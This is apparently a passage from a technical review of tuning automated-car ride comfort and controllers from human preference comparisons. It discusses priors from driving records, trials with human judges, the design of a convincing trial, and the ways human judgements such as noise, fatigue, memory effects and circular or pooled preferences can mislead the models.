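Over five trials, a search that used only comparisons needed 10 to 15 of them to match what the combined models had achieved before any comparisons. At two rides per comparison, the records saved 20 to 30 rides. This saving is far smaller than in the group's earlier test, although both tests used five weights and a simulated passenger made from driving data. One possible reason is that the later comparison-only search used sampling instead of Laplace's method, which may have made it more effective.

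*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao and Steimle, 2025) applies a similar idea to a virtual-reality keyboard, training the search on synthetic users before it adapts to real ones. Liao and Steimle can check whether the synthetic users were a good guide by measuring how well people perform with the keyboard, but passenger comfort has no comparable performance measure.

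Both driving papers used a model of a person's driving as the simulated passenger. The simulated passenger's preferences therefore matched the way some person drives, but a real passenger's may not.

### Do people want to be driven the way they drive?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students. Each drove a 9.6-mile route in a stationary simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode through some of the same situations in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of events and smoothed the recorded steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving from its quirks.

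On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks. In a task where they changed lanes around a slowing car, they preferred, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. Six of the 15 students never rated another style above their own in any task. The statistical test seems to treat the four tasks as if different people had done them, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

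The students were also poor at recognising their own driving style. Between 46% and 67% picked the wrong style as their own, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40. But in each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of their supposed style. A passenger who asks for a car that drives like him may therefore want a different style from the one in his driving records.

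Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator that moves. They recruited 42 people, of whom 32 finished and 10 dropped out with motion sickness. The participants steered along a rural road with more than 30 curves while the simulator controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded the steering and later replayed it as one of four automated styles. Average comfort ratings out of 10 were:

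| Style | Comfort |
|---|---|
| passive | 8.40 |
| centred in the lane | 7.92 |
| replay of the participant's own steering | 7.06 |
| sporty | 5.80 |

Only 18% of participants clearly recognised their own replay. The replay's low rating may partly reflect clumsy steering in an unfamiliar simulator rather than a dislike of their own style. The passive style also came from driving records, with limits taken from the 15th percentile of drivers in an earlier study on real roads. So records of human driving may still make a good prior if the engineer uses the cautious end of the range instead of the average.

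In a third simulator study, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a motorway and then adjusted an automated car on a screen until it felt comfortable. They settled on driving that was slower and smoother than their own, kept closer to the middle of the lane, and left longer gaps. The researchers compared each person's two drives on these four measures using *cosine similarity*, which is negative when two sets of measurements point in opposite directions. Most values were negative, and the researchers conclude that people's preferences were often the inverse of how they drove.

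That conclusion goes too far. The paper leaves unclear whether the researchers put both drives on one common scale. If they did, everyone choosing a slightly gentler ride would produce negative values even without an inverse relationship. People could not adjust lane position, so the more central driving may come from the controller. Everyone also drove manually first, and the paper reports no significance tests.

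The three studies have different weaknesses, but all found that, on average, people prefer to be driven more gently than they drive. Older studies are less consistent. Haselberger and colleagues cite some in which people preferred their own style, others that found the opposite, and two in which the preference depended on age.

An engineer could avoid the question by building the prior from what earlier passengers preferred. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) tested this approach with real judges, though on photographs. Three groups of 12 people adjusted photographs to suit a theme such as "warm" by choosing the best of 25 versions in each round. The search had no prior for the first group. For the other two groups, it used the first group's preferences and gave more weight to earlier users whose choices resembled the new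 user's.

| Group | Average rounds to a satisfactory photograph | Satisfied within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| no prior | 9.54 | 77% |
| prior from the same themes | 5.86 | 97% |
| prior from different themes | 7.41 | 96% |

The averages leave out the attempts that never satisfied the participant, so they probably understate the benefit. The results are good evidence that other people's preferences can shorten a search, even when the goals differ somewhat. They are weaker evidence of how many rides an engineer would save, because a person can compare 25 photographs at a glance but has to sit through each ride.

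### When the prior is wrong

If the prior is wrong, the passenger has to make extra comparisons. Theiner and colleagues let him overrule the virtual judge by assuming that its answers are noisier than his. Suppose they are ten times as noisy, and consider only rides A and B. When the two estimated scores are nearly equal, each virtual answer has a tenth of the influence of a real one. If the passenger prefers B once, the surrogate ranks B above A when the virtual judge has preferred A nine times, but he has to prefer B again when it has preferred A eleven times. The team recommends no ratio and leaves the choice to the engineer. A very high ratio lets the passenger overrule the virtual judge immediately, but the 243 virtual answers then contribute almost nothing, because the algorithm treats them as close to random.

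In the autoregressive model, the number of comparisons needed depends on how large the correction to the records is assumed to be. Suppose the records score A one point above B, the comparison noise is also one point, and the passenger prefers B every time. If the correction to the gap has a standard deviation of 1 point, B has the higher most probable score after 2 answers. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it takes 6 answers, and with 0.25 it takes 21. Six comparisons can take 12 rides, a large part of the 20 to 30 rides that the records saved. In practice, the passenger's answers about similar settings count too. The algorithm also estimates the likely size of the correction from his answers, so it can allow for a larger one if he keeps disagreeing with the records.

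All of this assumes that the passenger rides in B. If the prior overrates a bad ride, the search soon proposes it, and he says he dislikes it. But the search may never propose a good ride that the prior underrates, in which case nobody finds the mistake.

In the earlier EUBO example, the best ride so far scored 1.0, and the less promising of the two candidates had an expected gain of 0.008. Suppose the prior gives another ride, D, a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the passenger would score it at 2. D's expected gain is then about 0.000004, so the engineer will almost certainly never try it, and every answer she collects may be consistent with the prior. Cross-validation would not reveal the mistake either, because it only tests the surrogate on comparisons the passenger has already made.

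This could easily happen with slow cornering. Theiner and colleagues see it as an advantage that their virtual judge kept the search away from unnecessarily low cornering speeds. But these speeds were unnecessary by the standards of skilled drivers on a handling track, and the simulated passenger was a model of one of those drivers. A nervous passenger might want to take bends more slowly than any of them did, and the three simulator studies suggest that passengers who differ from drivers are more likely to want to go slower than faster. Neither of the group's tests included a passenger who wanted a ride unlike any recorded driver's.

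The methods differ in how easily they recover from such a mistake. Li and colleagues keep the earlier users' influence at full strength for three rounds and then remove it, so the search eventually relies only on the new user's choices. Settings that only the prior had ruled out become uncertain again, which gives the search a reason to try them. In regularised GLISp, the bonus for distance from earlier trials doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the search still has some reason to try distant settings with poor sensor scores. The virtual judge's 243 answers stay in the data throughout, and the engineer has to look for hidden mistakes herself.

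She can do this by setting aside a few rides for settings that the prior scores badly. Very gentle settings are the obvious choice, because a passenger who finds them too slow loses only a little time. Testing much harder braking than the prior allows would be more unpleasant for him and, judging by the simulator studies, less likely to be useful.

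## What trials with human judges have found

Most tests of preference-based tuning use a program as the judge. De Witte and colleagues say few studies show the methods working with a human operator, and they cite two, both from robotics. Cercola and colleagues call their suspension test "human-in-the-loop", but a program did the judging.

Some trials with human judges rely on a single expert, and others have people watch a simulated drive on a screen. Few have passengers compare rides on a road.

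### An engineer comparing plots

In the overtaking test by Zhu and colleagues, the first author was the only judge. The car travelled at 50 km/h and had to overtake another travelling at 40 km/h, and each run lasted 15 simulated seconds. The algorithm adjusted five settings: how often the controller recalculated, how far ahead it looked, how much of that time it planned changes for, how strongly it avoided changes in speed, and how strongly it avoided changes in steering angle.

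In one comparison that the paper illustrates, Zhu rejected a run with large sideways movements, even though the other run had slightly more aggressive steering. She reasoned that a car swinging sideways may cross into the next lane.

After 49 comparisons, she had a controller that overtook satisfactorily, on a task for which the team had failed to write a scoring function. The team did not test whether she could have done this as quickly by adjusting the five settings herself. The screen showed her the settings above the plots, and an engineer who expects a longer planning horizon to help may favour it before looking at the run. The simulation tracked only the car's position and heading, so it did not reproduce the vibration or body movement that a passenger would feel.

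The reactor test in the same paper did include a comparison, with the automatic search that used a written scoring function. Each search had 50 runs, but that count excludes the trials the team needed to write the function. Those trials relied on Zhu's preferences, so the function was hardly an independent alternative.

Catenaro, Dubbini and colleagues (2023) come closer to the damper example in *Active Preference Learning for Vehicle Suspensions Calibration*. They tuned a suspension from a user's preferences in a few dedicated experiments, whereas this kind of calibration often takes hours of driving. They then used the data to learn an index that weights vertical acceleration and pitch rate, and used that index to compare their method with an existing data-driven search.

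The researchers can measure the final settings against the index, but the index wouldn't reflect anything else the user disliked, such as a noise from the suspension. They could check directly by having the user ride with both finished calibrations and choose one.

### The expert's formula against the expert's choices

De Witte's team at Ghent University had a robot arm push a block about 42 cm. The algorithm adjusted four settings that determine how quickly the arm corrects different kinds of error. In each run, an expert made 15 comparisons, which took 30 pushes. The team ran three algorithms three times each, making 135 comparisons in all. The expert was satisfied with the result. In the two pushes pictured in the paper, the robot took about 20 seconds before tuning and about 6 afterwards.

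Before these runs, the expert had written a cost function with weights of 0.1 on duration, 1 on the final distance from the target and 1 on abrupt sideways movement. The expert's choices on the real robot put accuracy and smoothness further ahead of speed than these weights did. The team changed the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11, so that the pushes the expert liked best would also have the lowest costs. Relative to the weight on duration, the weight on distance became about 21 times as large as before, and the weight on abrupt movement about 31 times as large.

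Even the corrected formula sometimes ranked two pushes in the opposite order from the expert. These disagreements were rare among the tenth of pushes with the lowest costs. Among the rest, the expert agreed with the distance term only about half the time. The team looked for a pattern, such as the expert caring about different things early and late in the tuning, but found none clear enough to model.

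The learned function that agreed better with the expert was a Gaussian process fitted to all of the expert's comparisons. The team reports no test on comparisons left out of the fit.

This matters because a flexible function can match answers that contain no information. Suppose 15 comparisons involve 30 different combinations of settings. A sufficiently flexible function can match all 15 answers even if the expert tossed a coin each time, because it can score each winner above its loser without contradicting any other answer. A formula with three weights usually can't match them all. A Gaussian process is biased toward smooth scores, so it would match fewer of the coin tosses, but it would still have an advantage that has nothing to do with the expert's taste.

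A fairer test would use cross-validation to score both functions on comparisons left out of the fit. With 135 predictions, a success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect a large advantage for the learned function but might miss a small one.

The team also tested the learned function by using it in a standard automatic search to tune the robot without the expert, then running the resulting settings on the real robot. The expert's assessments agreed with the function's predictions. This is better evidence than the match with the old answers, because the pushes were new, but it depends on one expert's qualitative judgments.

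The automatic search also outperformed the original tuning, but only as measured by the learned function, which the search was minimising. Similarly, the runs guided by the written formula scored slightly better on that formula than the runs guided by the expert. Because each search did well on its own score, neither score can show which search found the better push. The expert could decide by comparing the best result from each search.

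A written formula can also be easier to reuse, an advantage that agreement with the expert doesn't measure. This one scores the movement of the block and the pusher, so an engineer could apply it to a different robot. The learned function scores the four settings directly, so it is no use on a robot where the same settings produce a different push. Likewise, a formula based on acceleration also works for a new car, while a surrogate for damper settings has to be fitted again.

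A written formula and a learned cost function can be used together. The formula gave a fairly low cost to one push that was slow and ended with a large correction, while the learned function gave it a high cost. The team noticed that the formula lacked a penalty for such corrections, and an engineer could add one. Looking at cases where the two functions disagree may therefore be a good way to improve a formula, whichever one better predicts the expert's judgments.

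### People watching simulated drives

Trials with more judges have mostly had them watch on a screen. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), 10 people answered 150 comparisons about a simulated car and an object-tossing task. For the car, the algorithm learned how much each person cared about keeping in lane, going fast, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Most people had similar priorities, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another mistook some collisions for near misses and found them acceptable for the sake of speed.

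Nobody felt those collisions, which may explain why two of the ten tolerated them. The others may have agreed partly because of their instructions. In a similar study from *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the researchers told participants to aim for safe and efficient driving, and people with the same goal tend to give similar answers.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, ran a better-controlled trial on a web page. Their simulated car asked questions during the drive, such as whether to slow down behind another car or overtake it on the right. It asked only when the algorithm estimated that the answer would improve the driving enough to be worth the interruption. The 22 participants tried this algorithm and two others in random order, without knowing which was which. One of the others asked at random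 moments, and the other when it was most uncertain how well its best action would turn out.

| | Myers's algorithm | Asks when uncertain | Asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| "The car drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

Participants rated five statements about each algorithm, and the new algorithm did significantly better than random questions on all five. Against the uncertainty rule, it did significantly better on only one, whether the questions came at important moments. So choosing questions with some care clearly helps, but there is little evidence that the new algorithm produces driving people like better.

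Participants had stated beforehand which speed and lane they preferred and which of the two mattered more, so the researchers could measure deviation from the preferred speed. Participants were also instructed to express consistent preferences. The trial therefore tested whether an algorithm can recover preferences that people can write down. That makes the results easy to check, but a passenger who wants a comfortable ride can't specify comfort with a number like a preferred speed.

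*User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) used complaints instead of comparisons. Twenty people watched videos of automated rides on three simulated maps, each with four possible routes. They could complain that the recommended route was too long, noisy or bumpy, and the algorithm adjusted its weights before recommending a route on the next map. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third. The number of people who ranked the recommended route first among the four rose from 4 to 12 to 19.

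The rankings are stronger evidence than the drop in complaints, since people may have complained less because they grew tired of complaining. But the viewers had to judge bumpiness by eye, and someone who accepts a stony road in a video may object to it within seconds in a car.

### Tuning a display for 117 people

The largest of these trials tuned what a car shows its passengers rather than how it drives. In *OptiCarVis*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) simulated a windscreen that can display the car's planned path, the pedestrians it has detected and other information. Their algorithm adjusted 16 settings, such as the size and transparency of each symbol. Instead of comparing displays, online participants rated the display after each 33-second ride for trust, perceived safety, predictability, mental load, acceptance and looks.

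The 117 participants were in six groups. In three groups, the algorithm tuned the display for each person. A fourth group saw a display averaged from eight experts' designs, a fifth designed their own with sliders, and the sixth had no display.

| Display | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Mental load (1 to 20, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| average of the experts' designs | −0.25 | 9.76 |
| participant's own design | −0.70 | 9.03 |
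| tuned from a random start | 1.32 | 6.71 |
| tuned from the experts' design | 0.95 | 6.12 |
| tuned from the participant's own design | 0.74 | 6.72 |

People felt less safe with displays they had designed themselves than with displays that an algorithm had tuned using their ratings. This is consistent with people being better at judging a display than designing one. The tuned groups did not differ significantly, although two of them started from an existing design and needed at most 10 rides instead of 15. Acceptance and looks did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

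However, the analysis favoured the tuned groups because it counted only the designs on the Pareto front for each person in those groups. Ratings vary by chance, so selecting the best-rated designs includes some that were just lucky. If a person rated the same display 15 times with random error, the highest rating would on average be about 1.7 standard deviations above that person's mean. Selecting on six ratings at once has a similar but weaker effect. Several ratings from one person are also not independent, so the differences look more certain than they are.

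Familiarity is another possible explanation. The tuned groups rode the same short route up to 15 times, while the groups that used the experts' design or their own design had one three-minute ride. A car probably seems more predictable, and perhaps safer, on a route the passenger knows. A better control group would have ridden the short route just as often with a display that never changed.

For twelve people, the algorithm stopped once they gave their display perfect ratings on everything. They might still have preferred another version in a side-by-side comparison, but they could not have rated it any higher.

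### What a convincing trial would need

These trials do not show whether comparisons give a passenger a better ride than an experienced engineer could. Researchers could test this by tuning a car for a passenger by comparisons, having an engineer tune the same car by hand with the same number of rides, and asking the passenger which ride is better. De Witte's team estimate that 30 pushes is roughly the number of steps an expert would take to tune the robot, so giving both methods the same number of rides would be realistic. However, they did not have an expert tune the robot by hand for comparison.

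In *Drive My Way* (2026), human evaluators could consistently recognise when a personalised driving model drove like a particular driver. That is evidence of successful imitation, but the simulator studies in the previous section found that people often want a gentler ride than their own driving would give them. Trials should therefore test which ride passengers prefer.

Neither the passenger nor the person asking the question should know which tuning is which, and the order should be random, because a passenger may favour the last ride. Böhle, Schick and Müller (2025) give a good model in *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators*, although they studied the realism of a simulator's steering and did not tune anything from preferences. Their participants drove a real car along a country road, then four simulated versions in random order without knowing which was which. The simulator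 repeated each driver's own speed from the real road, so nobody could mistake a difference in speed for a difference in steering.

Böhle's team also had every participant try every version, a design that needs far fewer people. They calculated that they needed at least 31 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Jansen's team, who put different people in each group, needed 111 to detect an effect of the same size.

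If 20 passengers each make one final choice between the two tunings, at least 15 must prefer the same one for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If 70% of all passengers would prefer the ride tuned by comparisons, researchers need about 50 passengers for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

Experts should judge some pairs twice, in opposite orders. De Witte's team suggest that an expert who seems inconsistent may be applying a complicated standard that the formula fails to capture. Repeats would help to distinguish this from real inconsistency. If the expert disagrees with the formula in the same way both times, the formula is probably missing something. If the answer changes, the expert was probably close to guessing.

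Repeating pairs also shows how well any cost function could predict a judge's answers. Suppose a judge gives the same answer to 80% of repeated pairs, and all the pairs are equally hard. He then gives his usual answer about 89% of the time, so even a perfect cost function would predict only about 89% of his answers. A written formula that predicted 85% would be nearly as good as possible, and a learned one that matched 97% would be fitting his mistakes.

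When each test run is short, researchers can check how close a search came to the best settings. *Experimental Automatic Calibration of a Semi-Active Suspension Controller via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes tuning a real car by driving it over a speed bump at 30 km/h and scoring each run with a written index instead of a human judge. The runs were short enough that the researchers could also test a whole grid of settings and compare the search's choice with the best on the grid. A passenger could do something similar with a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among 25 settings in 24 comparisons. The passenger would make some mistakes, so the winner might not be the best of the 25, but the passenger could then compare it directly with the search's choice.

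Settings that suit one bump may not suit another. Zhu judged every run on the same 15-second manoeuvre, so her controller may handle other traffic worse. Jansen's team used a longer route for the final rating so that people would see their displays in new situations. A ride-tuning trial should likewise make its final comparison on a road not used for tuning.

Having judges who feel the motion is the hardest requirement to meet, and the most important one for comfort. Researchers already meet it in other fields. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020), whom Myers and colleagues cite, used preferences to optimise the gait of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves a person's legs, and the wearer would almost certainly feel the result.

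Meinhardt, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Fly Away*, designed a trial to isolate the effect of motion. Forty people in virtual-reality headsets took simulated air-taxi flights while an algorithm tuned the taxi's display over 30 rounds. Half sat in a moving chair and half felt no motion. The same design would work for tuning a car's ride. One group could tune it by feel and another from video, and both could then compare the results in a real car. If the video group's settings were just as good, researchers could keep using screens, which are far cheaper.

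Böhle's moving simulator reproduced forward, sideways and vertical movement at half strength and filtered out slow changes, because a platform runs out of room if it accelerates in one direction for long. Passengers in such a simulator could compare sharp jolts much better than they could compare long, steady braking.

Motion also makes some people ill. In their steering study, Böhle and colleagues recruited 42 drivers and ended with 33 usable sets of data, and three of the drivers they lost had dropped out because of motion sickness. Such dropouts matter more in a study of comfort, because leaving them out would remove the passengers who have most to gain from a gentler ride. Researchers should therefore record which tuning made them stop.

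All this would take each passenger nearly two and a half hours if each ride lasted two minutes and there were 74 rides: 30 for tuning by comparisons, 30 for tuning by hand, 10 for five repeated pairs, and 4 for a final comparison on each of two new roads. Böhle's team limited their whole session to one hour. For 50 passengers, the riding would take more than 120 hours in total.

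## When the judgements themselves are unreliable

A passenger says that ride A was better than ride B, then says the opposite an hour later. A choice model treats such conflicts as random errors around a fixed score. This is reasonable if his errors are random, stay the same size all day and don't depend on which ride came first. The model also assumes that he had a score before anyone asked, that the score doesn't change, and that every judge in the data shares it. People break all of these assumptions, and some violations are much easier to correct for than others.

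### Noise and fatigue

The best-known figures on repeated comparisons come from choices between gambles, which don't require the judge to feel or remember anything. Hey and Orme (1994) had 80 people choose between 100 pairs of gambles and then choose again on another day, and about a quarter of the answers changed. If all the pairs are equally hard, this corresponds to an error rate of about 15% per answer. Passengers may do better or worse, depending mostly on how similar the rides are.

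At a 15% error rate, the minimum of 17 comparisons for finding one combination among 100,000 rises to 43.

The engineer can ask the same question up to three times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only 6% of the time. She can skip the third comparison when the first two agree, so each pair takes about 2.3 comparisons on average. But a surrogate already averages answers across similar settings, so a new pair nearby can often improve it more than a repeat.

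Repeating a comparison is also wasteful when the two rides are nearly equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer decides between two rides whose scores differ by d, the average loss from mistakes is d/(1 + e^d). This is 0.05 when d is 0.1, because choosing the wrong ride hardly matters, and 0.07 when d is 4, because the passenger rarely makes that mistake. The pairs worth repeating are those with d near 1.3, where the passenger is wrong roughly one time in five and the average loss is highest, at 0.28.

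An expert who reverses an answer may have been right both times. In the robot trials of De Witte and colleagues, someone put the block back by hand after each push, and its starting angle varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees over 630 pushes, so the same settings could produce different pushes. Traffic would cause the same problem on a road.

Fatigue makes judgements noisier. Suppose a passenger picks the better of two rides 88% of the time in the morning and 73% of the time two hours later, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that his noise has doubled. A model with a single noise level will give his late answers too much weight, and those answers usually compare the best remaining settings. The engineer can assign later answers a higher noise level, but to estimate it she needs to repeat pairs early and late in the session, which tires him further. It may be easier to stop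 and finish the next day.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Random errors average out, but a passenger can also be perfectly consistent in a way that no score can represent. Suppose three rides on the same route differ in only two respects:

| Ride | Journey time | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 2.0 m/s² |
| B | 22 minutes | 1.8 m/s² |
| C | 24 minutes | 1.6 m/s² |

The passenger can't feel a difference of 0.2 m/s² in braking, so he chooses the faster ride in each pair, preferring A to B and B to C. He can feel the difference in braking between A and C, and it bothers him more than four extra minutes, so he prefers C to A.

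The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) found circular preferences between gambles. Each gamble in a series had a slightly smaller prize and slightly better odds than the one before, and he displayed the odds in a way that made small differences hard to see. He tested eight people, picked from 18 because a first session suggested that they might have circular preferences. Most of them chose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series and the better odds when they were far apart. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined such experiments and concluded that nearly all the answers were consistent with rankings that vary from one occasion to the next but are never circular.

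If a passenger always prefers ride B to A, C to B, and A to C, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, as if he had answered by tossing a coin. A search that compares each new ride with the best so far doesn't detect this cycle, and its result depends on the order of the trials because the last ride always wins. For example, it ends with C if it tries the rides in the order A, B, C, and with A if the order is B, C, A.

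If a passenger prefers ride A to B, B to C and C to A, that one circle is weak evidence that his preferences are really circular. A passenger who guesses will produce a circle a quarter of the time, and one with a definite ranking and a 15% error rate will produce one about 13% of the time. The engineer should repeat all three pairs before she accepts the result. If the circle persists, she can compare rides that differ more, so that he feels every difference, though she can't do this in the last stage of tuning, when the candidates are close together. Adding a just noticeable difference in the overall score to her model won't explain the circle, because it never produces a circle of definite preferences. She could also model the preference for each pair directly, without a score, but then there may be no best ride to search for.

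### What the passenger remembers

The order in which people try options can affect which they prefer, but the usual choice models give the same probability whichever ride comes first. Mantonakis and colleagues (2009) asked people to compare several samples of the same wine without telling them it was the same, and the tasters tended to favour the first. With rides, the bias could go either way, because the passenger's memory of the first may have faded by the time they judge the second.

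Suppose a person comparing two rides favours the later one by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. They will then choose it 60% of the time when the rides are equally good, and half the time when it is worse by 0.4. An engineer can estimate this bias by adding one parameter to the choice model, provided the order of the rides varies. In GLISp's usual procedure, the new ride always comes after the best one so far, so a bias towards the later ride can't be distinguished from a preference for new settings. Separating the two would require running the old ride again after the new one in some comparisons. Doing this for half of 49 comparisons would raise the number of runs from 50 to about 75.

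Memory also changes how a ride seems afterwards. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an episode roughly by its worst moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted.

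A ride could be misremembered in the same way. Suppose ride A has a discomfort of 5 for ten minutes, and ride B is the same but continues for two more minutes at a discomfort of 2. The total discomfort, summed over the minutes, is 50 for A and 54 for B. The average of the worst moment and the last is 5 for A and 3.5 for B, so a passenger who judges by that average will prefer B, even though it includes all the discomfort of A and more. A planner tuned on such answers would learn to end every trip gently, even if that made the trip longer.

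Whether this is a mistake depends on what the tuning is for. An operator who wants passengers to come back has reason to care about what they remember. In a later trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) with 682 patients, doctors extended some of the colonoscopies by briefly leaving the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful. The patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another. But for someone who commutes an hour a day, comfort during the ride matters too, and a pleasant last two minutes doesn't seem to make up for a miserable half hour. The engineer can collect both kinds of evidence by having the passenger rate his comfort with a dial during each ride and compare the rides afterwards. If the ratings and the comparison disagree, she can show him the dial readings and ask him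 to compare the rides again.

Shorter rides give passengers less to forget, but they don't capture motion sickness. It is also unclear what passengers are comparing when they experience only part of a journey.

### What a comparison is about

Engineers usually assume that a judge adds up the good and bad moments in each clip and prefers the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the shortfall is

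V(start) − (total score during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total that anyone could still achieve from that point. They call it regret, but it concerns the behaviour in one clip, while the regret of a search concerns the settings it ends up with.

In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the impact. The other shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose a scrape scores −5 and a crash scores −100. The first clip totals 0 because nothing has happened yet, and the second totals −5, so a judge who adds up the scores within each clip prefers the first. But the first car started out safe and ended up unable to avoid a crash, so it fell 100 short of the best it could have done. The second car did the best it could, so its shortfall is zero.

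The researchers tested this with 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who learned the scoring rule in dollars and then watched clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Converted to an average probability for the answers people gave, the results were 57% for the shortfall model, 54% for the total-score model and 50% for guessing. The shortfall model therefore described these people better, but neither model described them well. Scores learned under the shortfall model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, while both models led to it when there were many.

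The difference matters most for comfort when a car brakes hard for a good reason. In the experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues, the passengers who accepted harder braking for a pedestrian may have been judging the decision to brake as well as the deceleration. An algorithm that treats their judgements as measuring only total discomfort would learn that they don't much mind hard braking, and might then brake hard on an empty road. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this kind of misreading.

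Comparing complete journeys avoids the problem in the special case where both journeys start from the same situation, both finish, and actions have predictable results. The two models then give the same probabilities. But complete journeys are harder to remember than clips, so the engineer may be replacing one bias with another.

She could also teach the judge to answer the way the algorithm expects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in a similar grid world in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Groups of 10 people learned to calculate either the total or the shortfall, and both groups' answers moved significantly towards the rule they had learned. When other groups learned a rule in one setting and applied it in another, only the training on totals carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating shortfall and then learning a new game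 tired people out, and those participants reported more difficulty concentrating.

In the original setting, however, the group trained on totals produced a worse learned score than the untrained group, even though its answers fitted the model better. A close fit between the judge and the model therefore does not guarantee a good surrogate. A more basic obstacle to using this training for comfort is that participants could calculate totals because the researchers had given them the scoring rule, and nobody has such a rule for comfort.

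### Preferences that the question creates

A passenger may not have a preference until someone asks, but the discussion so far assumes that he already has one and that his answer reports it more or less accurately.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets of roughly equal expected value. One gave a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a one-in-three chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. Of 173 people, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. No single score for each bet can produce both answers. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the amount when pricing.

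People's ratings of rides could conflict with their comparisons in the same way. An engineer could ask for both and trust the ranking more where they agree. If they disagree, she won't know which to believe, and the person may not have had a preference before being asked.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed three groups of nine people the same clips and changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards totals, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, a question designed to make people think about where each path left the van significantly moved their answers towards a model other than the intended one. With groups this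 small, the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but an engineer can't assume that "better", "more comfortable" and "the one you would take to work" are the same question, so she should settle the wording before tuning starts.

The researchers interpret their results as changes in how people express a fixed preference. That is plausible in their game, where everyone had learned the same scores. With comfort, nobody could tell a change in expression from a change in preference. They also cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A passenger who knows that his answers will shape the car may choose the driving he thinks people ought to want.

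Even a settled preference can change. People who undergo the same sickening motion repeatedly tend to become less sick, and a passenger who is nervous on his first automated ride may find the same driving slow a month later. Suppose he prefers the gentle setting to the brisk one in 15 of his first 20 comparisons, and the brisk one in 15 of the next 20. Each setting then has 20 votes, so fitting a model with fixed preferences would wrongly suggest that he can't tell them apart, even though he had a preference in each set of 20.

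The engineer can give old answers less weight. If an answer's weight halves with every 20 that follow, the passenger's early nervousness gradually stops affecting the model, but all his answers together will never count for more than about 29 new ones. She also has to decide whether to tune for him as a nervous passenger or as an experienced one. Tuning for his experienced taste is no use if the first rides put him off coming back, so it probably makes sense to start gently and ask him again after a month. The tuning session may itself change his taste, since 60 trial rides give him a lot of experience as a passenger.

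### Several judges

An engineer who wants one setting for many passengers can fit a single surrogate to all their comparisons. Suppose 60% of passengers slightly prefer a brisk ride, A, to a gentle ride, B, and for them A scores 1 point higher. The other 40% get carsick in A, and for them B scores 5 points higher. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

If everyone answers without error, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the pooled surrogate ranks it first. It would also rank A first if the 60% preferred A by 5 points, in which case A really would be better on average. More answers of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

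Errors can help. If the passengers follow the Bradley–Terry model, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the others choose B more than 99% of the time. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the surrogate ranks B first. The majority's inconsistent choices show how little they care, but only if both groups are equally good at telling rides apart.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but that the algorithm doesn't receive, such as who is answering. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating each of the others.

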